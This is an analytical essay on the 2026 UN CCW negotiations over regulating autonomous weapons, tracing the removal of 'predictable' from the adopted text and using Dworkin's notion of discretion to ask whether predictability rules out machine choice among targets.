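That was the last recorded debate on the word. The group moved to informal meetings, which observers such as Stop Killer Robots did not attend. On Friday afternoon the chair proposed that the meeting "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for finishing after a deadline, and that the parties meet again at 7.30 pm to complete and adopt the report. This is why the chair dates the adoption to 4 September and Human Rights Watch dates it to the early hours of 5 September.

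Human Rights Watch reports that the final version removed the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States", for weakening the text by insisting on changes to provisions that had wide support. The transcripts are consistent with this and also record objections from China and Israel, but they do not show who finally removed the words or what anyone conceded in return.

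Thursday's statements suggest why the objectors prevailed. Many governments described the draft as imperfect but acceptable. The German ambassador said that nothing in it would keep Germany from joining a consensus. Norway called it a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that it would struggle to accept anything weaker. Brazil said that further dilution would be untenable. Yet the group diluted the text, and nobody blocked it. States that wanted the word could expect to raise it again in later negotiations, whereas a failure to agree in September could have ended the process. The objectors had less to lose from such a failure, particularly those such as Russia that saw no convincing case for new rules.

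Lack of time also made it harder to agree on the word. The group took up the subparagraph in detail only two days before its deadline, after spending much of its time on the definition of an autonomous weapon and the paragraphs on human control. A sentence with "adequately predictable" might have satisfied Türkiye, India, France, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom, and on Wednesday Israel too. That would have left China, Russia (which was asking for a definition) and the United States (which was asking for a clearer link to IHL).

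### What the adopted text contains

The adopted report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, defines the weapons by what they can do. The chair read the group's understandings into the record on Friday, and the United Nations transcript gives them in full. A system counts if it can find and attack targets by itself, whatever its designers intended it for. The definition covers a weapon that chooses among objects within a category of target, but not an attack on a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, that its planners have identified themselves. A munition sent into the valley to look for tanks would be covered, but one sent against a column of tanks that a scout had already found would probably not be.

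The report also affirms that IHL applies and sets out prohibitions and other rules based on it. Paragraph 32, the ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, had drawn objections all week. The text still had a paragraph 32 on Friday, when Türkiye listed it among the provisions containing the word "must".

The December draft had required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That phrase was itself a compromise that left out "meaningful", the word campaigners had used since 2013, and let the degree of control vary with the situation. On 1 September two civil society organisations held an event at the talks whose title included "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'", according to UNODA's programme.

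The adopted text changes the order to "control and human judgement". In the old order "human" can describe both nouns, but in the new one it describes only "judgement". Read strictly, the new phrase would let software exercise the control as long as a person exercised the judgement. The Nottingham University delegate objected to this on Thursday and asked the group to insert "human" before "control". Stop Killer Robots was less worried about the wording of that day's draft, which it thought still recognised that people exercise control. It was more concerned that states would treat the measures for exercising control as optional. Sri Lanka raised a related objection to the words "as feasible", which the chair had added to a neighbouring paragraph. It argued that a duty that applies only when feasible becomes a matter of operational preference.

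Human Rights Watch also lists as losses the references to ethical considerations and to the design and development of weapons. Canada had objected to the ethics reference because IHL does not oblige anyone to consider ethics. The final text is also narrower in scope, covering only IHL rather than all of international law. On Thursday the chair had already removed the paragraph under which states would refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. South Korea and Sweden had wanted exceptions for research and countermeasures, while Türkiye, Israel and Russia had wanted the paragraph removed.

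The text keeps a weaker form of the predictability requirement. Presenting the report a few days later, the chair told the Review Conference's preparatory committee that the measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its "anticipated effects" in different circumstances, according to the United Nations transcript. An earlier draft would have required states to ensure understanding, but the chair changed the wording to "can be understood" because understanding is difficult to ensure. A state can therefore comply by making sure that people are able to understand the weapon, even if a particular commander does not.

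### Does "anticipated and limited" do the same work?

The July draft used "anticipated" in a prohibition and "predictable" in a recommendation. The prohibition covered the use, in particular circumstances, of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, a test close to operational predictability. The recommendation, addressed to states that develop, test and buy weapons, concerned how a weapon performs its functions, which is close to technical predictability.

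The ban matters more than the recommendation for judging a particular attack. A munition with an excellent test record might satisfy the recommendation but still breach the ban if its user sent it into a valley without knowing what traffic to expect.

The ban does much less before the attack. Suppose an army buys a munition, tests it only in open country and issues it to units fighting in forests. The ban forbids a commander to launch it if nobody can anticipate the effects, but does not require the procurement office to find out how it behaves among trees. A commander under pressure may have no way of finding out. The recommendation on predictability was addressed to the people who could fix the problem. The surviving requirement on understanding may fill part of the gap, depending on how seriously governments take it.

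The ban also does little to help investigators. Firing the opaque munition into waters that hold only enemy warships complies with the ban, yet nobody may be able to explain afterwards why the munition hit a particular ship. The words "traceable" and "explainable" addressed that problem.

Even as a rule for users, the ban depends on a disputed word, "anticipated". Israel wanted to delete it so that the paragraph would match Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, which mentions only effects that cannot be limited. It argued that IHL requires attackers to make reasonable efforts to assess the expected collateral damage with the information reasonably available, but does not require that a weapon's effects can be anticipated for its use to be lawful. Israel also argued that unexpected things happen in battle and that a rule against them would be impossible to follow. The United States, by contrast,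 complained that the paragraph duplicated existing rules. Austria said that it fully reflected existing law.

Israel is right about the wording of Article 51. But even under its alternative, a commander who has no idea what might trigger a weapon cannot make a reasonable assessment of the expected damage. The two positions differ only when a commander has made every reasonable effort and still cannot tell what the weapon will do. The ban would then forbid using it, while under Israel's reading the effort might be enough. That case hardly ever arises with an ordinary bomb aimed at a known building, but it could arise often with an autonomous weapon that runs opaque software, which is a reason to keep the word "predictable".

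The phrase "as required by IHL" makes the ban easier to accept because the ban then goes no further than existing law. But Israel and Austria disagree about how far existing law goes, so the phrase does not settle their dispute, and adding "predictable" would not have settled it either. A sentence specifying what the user has to know before launch, along the lines of the ICRC's 2024 proposal, would have helped.

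### What the Review Conference left open

The GGE recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse its elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Support for a treaty had grown quickly. According to Human Rights Watch, it rose from the 42 states behind the joint statement of September 2025 to 76 states by September 2026, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

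At the preparatory committee in September, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. It argued that another round of discussion would solve nothing and that states should now negotiate. Russia welcomed the report but repeated that existing law was sufficient, and wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion. The United Kingdom and China both hoped for a new mandate that built on the report and that everyone could accept.

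The conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reproduces two accounts of the result. Swissinfo reported that nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a legally binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, but that the United States and others opposed a specific mandate to do so. It also reported that campaigners called the outcome the lowest common denominator. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the result a significant step forward because states had agreed to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the use of these weapons.

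Both accounts can be accurate. The new mandate, for 2027 and 2028, moves the group from formulating elements to drafting an instrument, but leaves open whether that instrument will be a binding treaty or a set of recommendations. States can therefore draft for two years without settling the question. This affects the wording, because governments that would accept "adequately predictable" as advice may resist it as an obligation, and others may insist on it only if it is binding.

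The word "predictable" could return. Ireland, Norway and Chile described the 2026 text as a starting point for further work, and Ireland expects to reintroduce concepts that the group dropped. But Türkiye stated for the record that the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument, and that "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond existing IHL. The parties still decide by consensus, so a state that objected to "predictable" in 2026 can object again in 2027.

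## Does requiring predictability rule out machine discretion?

The text the GGE adopted in September 2026 covers weapons that choose among objects in a category of target. If a predictability requirement forbade every choice that no person had fixed in advance, it would forbid all of these weapons, even a ship's gun that picks which of two incoming missiles to shoot first. The ICRC proposed to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, so its position is coherent only if a weapon can be predictable and still have some discretion. Whether that is possible depends on what "discretion" means.

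### Three kinds of discretion

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967), in *The Model of Rules*, distinguished three meanings of the word. Dworkin was arguing against the theory that judges are free to make new law whenever the existing rules run out, and thought that the theory's defenders had confused these meanings:

- Judgement in applying a standard. A lieutenant orders a sergeant to take the five most experienced men on patrol. The sergeant has to judge who they are, and can get it wrong.
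- The final say. A baseball umpire rules on whether the runner or the ball reached the base first, and no other official can overturn the ruling.
- Freedom from any standard. The lieutenant tells the sergeant to pick any five men. The sergeant may choose stupidly or out of spite, but no choice of five men would disobey the order.

Dworkin compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, an area that a surrounding belt of restrictions leaves open.

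A weapon can have all three kinds of discretion. The words "judges" and "chooses" here describe what its software does with sensor data and do not imply that it has a mind. A munition that may attack only tanks applies a standard when it classifies a blurred shape in smoke. "Tank" is easier to apply than "surrendering" or "excessive", but the software can misapply any of them.

An autonomous weapon's decision is final whenever nobody can stop its strike in time. The umpire's ruling is final because the rules of baseball make it so, but IHL gives a weapon no authority, and people answer for what it does. West (2024) argues in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* that a state deploying weapons that operate probabilistically accepts the risk. The state is then responsible for any violation, even if no individual was at fault.

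If a munition's instructions are to destroy one of eight tanks and don't favour any of them, no standard governs its choice. This freedom is narrow, like that of a sergeant who may pick any five men for a patrol but may not take civilians or turn the patrol into a raid. A weapon that could determine what counts as a target, or where to look for one, would have much wider freedom because it would be setting its own limits.

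Software can have discretion in Dworkin's sense even if its code and inputs determine every output, because that discretion depends on what the instructions leave open. The eight-tank order leaves the munition's choice of tank open.

### The argument that they exclude each other

The case for answering yes is short:

1. A weapon has discretion over an outcome only if no person fixed that outcome in advance.
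2. A weapon is predictable only if its user can foresee the outcome.
3. A user who foresees the outcome and launches the weapon has fixed it.
4. A predictable weapon therefore has no discretion.

The way engineers build these weapons strengthens the argument. If designers could foresee the right choice in every situation, they could write it as a rule, and the weapon would not need to choose. According to *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and van Engers, 2021), armies first automated tasks that followed clear rules, but classifying and ranking targets in complicated places calls for more flexible software, which is often built with machine learning and is harder to predict. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2016), the international lawyer Robin Geiss told a CCW expert meeting that higher levels of autonomy "mean lower levels of control and foreseeability".

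In a moral version of the argument, a fully predictable weapon is like a missile. People do not think of missiles as deciding anything, so objections to machines that decide whom to kill would not apply to such a weapon. A predictability rule would then permit only weapons that, like missiles, do not decide whom to kill.

The comparison with missiles comes from the debate around the CCW's expert meetings. UNODA's programme (2016) for the third meeting lists Wendell Wallach on a panel on 12 April 2016, with "predictability" among the concepts to discuss. The IEET published his statement to the experts as an essay four days later. He expanded it into an article for the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, which makes the comparison with cruise missiles.

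The article imagines a four-legged robot that carries explosives to the coordinates of a military outpost and blows up there. Before the robot arrives, the outpost becomes a makeshift hospital. Wallach calls such a weapon "dumb" and compares it to a cruise missile, because commanders can do little to change where either one strikes after launch. He thinks this similarity makes a ban harder to achieve, though it doesn't excuse the robot. He argues that a ban on dumb autonomous weapons would soon become a campaign against cruise missiles too, so states would insist on a definition that separated the two.

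WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report, explained the ICRC's concern by contrasting autonomous weapons with bullets, whose trajectories are predictable.

The comparison is sound for the robot, because a cruise missile would have destroyed the same hospital, and in either case the fault would lie with the people who launched the weapon without a way to check the site again. But the robot did not choose its target, so the example is little help in judging weapons that do. The ICRC also asks for less than full predictability, and Wallach told the experts that "nothing less than a law of physics is absolutely predictable".

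### Foreseeing what could happen without foreseeing what will

The short argument fails at step 3, because a user can foresee all the possible outcomes without knowing which one will occur. Suppose eight enemy tanks stand in a marked area with nobody else nearby, and the commander launches a munition that can strike once. There are nine possible outcomes, a strike on any one of the eight tanks or no strike at all, and the commander can check them all.

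On the ICRC's reading of IHL, the user has to be satisfied that *S* contains nothing unlawful. The weapon has discretion if *S* has more than one member and no person settles which of them happens, so the user can meet the ICRC's requirement even when the weapon has discretion. If the commander sends three such munitions and each hits a different tank, there are 56 possible combinations of targets. The commander still has to check only eight tanks, unless the strikes could together do harm that none would do alone, for example by blocking every road out of a village.

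In terms of Dworkin's doughnut, the user has to foresee the belt but may leave the hole open.

IHL leaves a munition less discretion than military orders suggest. Under Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I, an attacker who can choose between several military objectives offering a similar advantage must choose the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. If one of the eight tanks stands beside a farmhouse, a strike on it might be proportionate, but the attacker should still prefer the other seven. A commander can comply by leaving the farmhouse out of the marked area. The munition's choice is therefore free of any legal standard only among targets whose attack would put civilians at about the same risk.

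A moral objection remains, because each tank has a crew and the munition's software determines which crew dies. Wallach proposed that only moral agents should make life-and-death decisions about humans, and the munition violates this principle however well the commander has checked *S*. The principle may be too strict, since a mortar bomb that lands in a trench also kills some soldiers and spares others without anyone choosing between them. Those who find the munition worse than the mortar bomb object to a machine selecting who dies, and making the weapon more predictable would not answer that objection.

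### Why commanders can rely on unpredictable soldiers

The law lets an officer send a platoon into a village without knowing which soldier will fire, at whom or when. *Meaningful human command* (2023) applies the same standard to human and machine units. Both must obey orders, but they have discretion to interpret them and to deviate from a plan when required. If the law does not require an officer to predict each soldier's acts, it is hard to see why it should require a commander to predict each act of a weapon.

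An officer who trusts soldiers relies on their pattern of conduct. West attributes this kind of confidence to predictability, training and discipline, and thinks similar confidence in weapons is possible. West concedes that a weapon based on machine learning will never be entirely predictable. Testing, programmed constraints and limits on use could still make it predictable enough for a responsible commander. Such a weapon could also be supervised roughly as a careful officer supervises a new platoon. West draws on the legal scholar Peter Margulies, who would require a unit to monitor it continuously, review its performance after each action and be able to shut it down at any time.

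Machines are easier to assess than soldiers in one respect, because engineers can run the same software through the same encounter thousands of times. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) argues that nearly every critique of these weapons assumes they are unacceptable because they are not human, and he disputes that assumption. If Heller is right, a weapon's lack of compassion does not by itself make its conduct less trustworthy than a soldier's.

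But the law trusts soldiers partly because they have legal duties of their own, which weapons do not. Soldiers must refuse an order to shoot prisoners and can go to prison for obeying it. Commanders are criminally responsible for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or had reason to know of them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The threat of punishment therefore gives soldiers a reason to follow the law and commanders a reason to supervise them. A munition cannot commit a crime, so this threat can deter only the people around it.

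People also predict what others will do through shared understanding. An officer who tells soldiers to leave alone anyone who has given up can expect them to know roughly what that means, even in situations they have never discussed. Raban, in *The Fallacy of Legal Certainty*, disputes the common belief that clear rules give more certainty than vague standards such as "reasonableness". Military orders may be an example, because a vague order can produce quite predictable conduct among people who understand it in the same way. An image classifier does not share that understanding, so its engineers have to find out by testing what it classifies as giving up.

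Soldiers' and machines' mistakes are also distributed differently. Suppose 20 soldiers each have an independent 5% chance of misreading an unfamiliar gesture of surrender. On average one of them gets it wrong, and ten practically never do. If 20 munitions run the same software and there is a 5% chance that it misreads the gesture, the average is still one mistake, but either all 20 munitions make it or none do. An army might not lose confidence in the software until 20 people had died.

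The qualities that make a soldier trustworthy may also be hard to build into a weapon without making it less predictable. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2016), speaking on the same panel as Wallach, said that lawful autonomous action requires situational awareness, whether the action is by humans, machines or a combination of them. Wallach said in his statement that a weapon will need learning capabilities to have even modest situational awareness, and that learning raises the risk of uncertain behaviour. If both are right, giving a weapon the situational awareness of a good soldier would also make it harder to test.

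The comparison with soldiers shows that the law can tolerate choices left open by an order, but not that any particular weapon deserves the same confidence as a trained platoon. Engineers need evidence about the weapon itself to justify that confidence. Wallach's article cites work by Heather Roff and David Danks, who concluded that establishing soldiers' trust in weapons that learn or plan would take significant time, training and cost.

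### Four weapons

Suppose a munition may strike any tank inside a marked area of two square kilometres during the next hour. It chooses which tank to strike, makes the final decision if no one is watching, and uses some judgement in recognising tanks. If a scout has found no civilians, no wrecks that people might be sheltering in, and no other vehicles that the software confuses with tanks, the user can foresee enough for the weapon to pass the test, even though it chooses the tank. The UN draft of December 2025, as recorded by the GGE on LAWS, included a similar limit and called for autonomous weapons to be kept within a "defined perimeter" and restricted to military objects.

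Suppose the munition's software ranks targets by criteria learned from past battles, putting first whichever vehicle it associates with the collapse of an enemy unit. If it only orders a list of eight tanks that the commander has already cleared, every possible order is lawful, and the commander can foresee what matters without knowing why the software ranks the third tank above the fifth. The same software becomes a problem if it can rank objects that nobody has cleared. For example, it may have learned that vehicles with many antennas are valuable, and could then give a high rank to a television crew's van because of its antennas.

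Ranking also raises a difficulty when the targets are near civilians. A munition that weighs a tank's military value against the danger to a nearby house is applying the proportionality rule, and its user cannot know beforehand which trade-offs it will accept. West suggests programming such systems not to strike if the expected civilian harm reaches a set threshold. This would return much of the judgement to the people who set the threshold, who would have to defend it even for the least valuable target on the list. The weapon would still have to estimate the harm correctly.

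A third munition attacks tanks but does not fire when its software classifies the crew as surrendering. That classification involves judgement in applying a legal standard. West quotes the ICRC's commentary on the usual signs of surrender, which include laying down weapons, raising hands, and waving a white flag while leaving a shelter or a tank. West notes that the literature does not yet describe any weapon that can reliably recognise these signs in battle, though developers are working on it.

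Whether this munition passes the test depends on whether its user is relying on the surrender function to make the launch lawful. If the user has no reason to expect anyone to surrender in the next hour, the launch would be lawful without the function, so including it can only save lives. If crews are already surrendering, the user needs the function to work. Suppose ten crews try to surrender over several launches and the software has an independent 80% chance of recognising each attempt. The chance that it attacks at least one surrendering crew is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

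West plays down this danger by arguing that any target's status may change after an attack begins, even when a soldier uses a rifle. On this view, the test is whether the person was a lawful target when the strike was launched, given the information available at the time. With a rifle or a shell, only seconds pass between firing and impact. A munition that searches for an hour gives crews much longer to surrender, and if only the moment of launch matters, the attack can count as lawful even though everyone on the ground could see the white flag. The duty to cancel an unlawful attack suggests that the user cannot rely only on the target's status at launch.

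The fourth munition may change its own mission limits. If it finds no tanks in the marked area, it extends the search to the next valley or adds armoured cars to its target profile. The commander checked the first valley, so the munition could now strike things the commander never considered. This discretion is incompatible with predictability because it removes the boundary that made the other choices acceptable. The clause on mission parameters in the UN drafts addresses this case, and Wallach called it "foolhardy" to deploy systems that can alter their own programming.

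A weapon changing its own limits is a problem only if no person approved the widest limits it could reach. A munition that shrinks its search area after detecting a bus only removes possible strikes. If a commander clears two valleys before launch and orders the munition to move to the second if it finds nothing in the first, the munition is following a rule within a larger boundary that the commander approved.

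Software not designed for targeting can also move the boundary. Kwik and van Engers point out that functions such as navigation can influence or even determine how a weapon uses force. A drone that learns to avoid air defences might discover that it is safest above a town. It would then be using the same target profile over a different area. Designers who want the limits to hold therefore need to enforce them with a part of the system that the learning software cannot change.

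### Predictably unlawful

A weapon without discretion can break the law in a way that everyone could have foreseen. The gun that fires at every human-sized source of heat can do this, and so can a munition that attacks anything shaped like a tank. The munition will attack a tank whose crew is waving a white flag, and a burnt-out hull in which medics are treating the wounded. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) makes a similar point when it warns against fearing only machines with minds of their own, since systems that people understand and control can also cause horror by doing exactly what their operators intended.

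Often, though, a rigid weapon does something its operators did not intend. A 2018 American working paper for the GGE, as West describes it, held that the key issue is to ensure that machines "help effectuate the intention" of commanders. A robot sent to destroy an outpost fails to do that if it follows its program and destroys a hospital instead. Predictability protects the commander's intention only if the commander also foresees when following the program will produce an unintended result.

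Flexible software can therefore do less harm overall and still be harder to use lawfully. Suppose two munitions each encounter 200 tanks over a campaign, and the crews of four of those tanks are surrendering. The rigid munition attacks all four, so it carries out four unlawful strikes. The learned one carries out three, because it recognises three of the surrenders but attacks the fourth crew and two objects that nobody had anticipated, such as a tracked excavator.

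Commanders can change these totals by using what they know. They know exactly how the rigid munition goes wrong, so they can stop launching it where crews are surrendering, which could bring its four unlawful strikes close to zero. They can keep the learned munition away from surrendering crews too, but that would not prevent the two strikes that nobody could have described beforehand. If commanders still launch the rigid munition where crews are surrendering, it does more harm than the learned one, and they have less excuse because they knew what would happen.

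Much of the burden of rigidity therefore falls on the army, which sometimes has to forgo the weapon when it would like to use it. This is a real disadvantage in a war for survival. The need for this restraint is also why predictability cannot replace the ordinary rules of IHL, since a forecast of unlawful harm protects people only if someone acts on it.

### Could the discretion to hold fire be exempt?

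A less restrictive requirement would demand predictability only for strikes, and let weapons refrain for reasons that nobody could foresee. Refraining can only remove possible strikes from the set the user has checked. It also fits the rule that a person must be treated as a civilian in case of doubt. West proposes several such measures, including weighting a system heavily towards classifying people as civilians and programming it never to attack children or hospitals.

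Exempting a function that holds fire from the predictability test is safe if the use would have been lawful without that function. If a commander has lawfully approved an attack on eight tanks, the attack is still lawful when the munition unexpectedly spares one. But any choice to attack can easily be described as a choice not to hold fire. Suppose a manufacturer gives a weapon permission to shoot everyone in a town and software that makes it hold fire whenever it detects a civilian. The weapon formally has discretion only to hold fire, but in practice its software determines who counts as a soldier, and a civilian may die each time it fails to hold fire. Exempting that software would exempt the whole weapon from the test.

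Reliance causes similar trouble in less extreme cases. Suppose a function prevents 90% of wrongful attacks. If commanders keep using the munition as before, it wrongly attacks a tenth as many civilians, but if they feel safe enough to send it past ten times as many civilians, the benefit disappears. Beyond that point, there are more deaths than there would be without the function. A law could prevent this by requiring users to judge each launch as if the function did not exist. Users who want to take the function into account when deciding where to launch have to show how often it works, which brings back the demand for predictability.

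A munition that holds fire on one tank may also fly on and attack another later, closer to houses. The exemption should therefore cover only a weapon that stops altogether after holding fire, or one whose user has cleared every alternative target for the whole time it can remain in the air.

Holding fire can also do harm. If a gun defending a hospital ship fails to fire at an incoming missile, patients may die. Wallach thought that weapons protecting refugees might deserve an exception to a ban, and people who depend on such a weapon need to know that it will fire. These failures would not involve IHL's limits on attacks, but commanders would have good reason to demand that a weapon be predictable both in firing and in holding fire.

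Enemies could exploit restraint if they learned what triggers it. IHL forbids fighters to feign surrender in order to kill, but a force that did so anyway could make the munition useless. Kwik and van Engers note that designers may add randomness to stop enemies from gaming a system, which makes it less predictable in another respect. An army could also quietly change the software so that it holds fire less readily. Someone who then raised both hands could not know whether the munition still recognised the gesture. People who want to surrender have the strongest interest in predictable restraint, and an exemption designed only around the user's knowledge would not account for them.

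It makes sense to allow a weapon discretion to hold fire as an extra safeguard when the launch was already lawful, and to treat that discretion like any other function when someone relies on it.

### What each standard excludes

The ICRC's wording and the UN drafts' ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit both concern a weapon's effects, and neither requires the user to foresee each act. A rule about the set of possible effects does not demand "absolute predictability", so Türkiye's complaint that the GGE's draft did so would have been fair only against a rule about single acts. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye also said that references to control and human judgement do not require "constant direct human control". A weapon that makes some choices itself within approved limits is consistent with that reading too.

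| Discretion | ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons | UN's "anticipated and limited" |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among targets the user has cleared, by a plain rule | Allowed | Allowed |
| Choosing among cleared targets by learned criteria that nobody can explain | Probably forbidden under the 2024 treaty language; unclear under the 2021 wording | Allowed |
| Judging whether something is a lawful target | Allowed only if users can understand, foresee and explain what triggers a strike | Allowed if users can foresee the likely errors and limit their effects |
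| Final say over a strike | Not forbidden in itself | Not forbidden in itself |
| Widening its own limits | Forbidden | Forbidden unless a person has approved the widest limits |
| Holding fire | Allowed if the launch is lawful without it | Allowed if the launch is lawful without it |

The ICRC's other proposals narrow the remaining discretion. An operator who can switch a weapon off in time can override its decisions. In August 2026 the ICRC also repeated its request for a ban on targeting people. That ban could allow the munition that spares surrendering tank crews, because it targets tanks, but would rule out a gun that aims at soldiers and judges who is surrendering, however reliably it does so.

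The two standards differ mainly over opaque software that ranks targets a commander has already cleared. Such software meets the UN's test, as does an opaque munition fired into waters that hold only enemy warships, but in neither case could anyone give the explanation that the ICRC's 2024 language requires. The ICRC renewed its call for a ban on unpredictable weapons when the Review Conference ended, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported, so negotiators will have to decide whether the lack of an explanation matters.

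Being unable to explain the software's choices matters least when the target list is short and every item is a tank far from any house, since an investigator would not need to know why the tanks were hit in that order. It matters much more if something the weapon hits turns out not to be a tank. The investigator would then need to know whether the commander had approved that target by mistake or the software had gone beyond the list, and this may be impossible to establish if nobody can explain the software.
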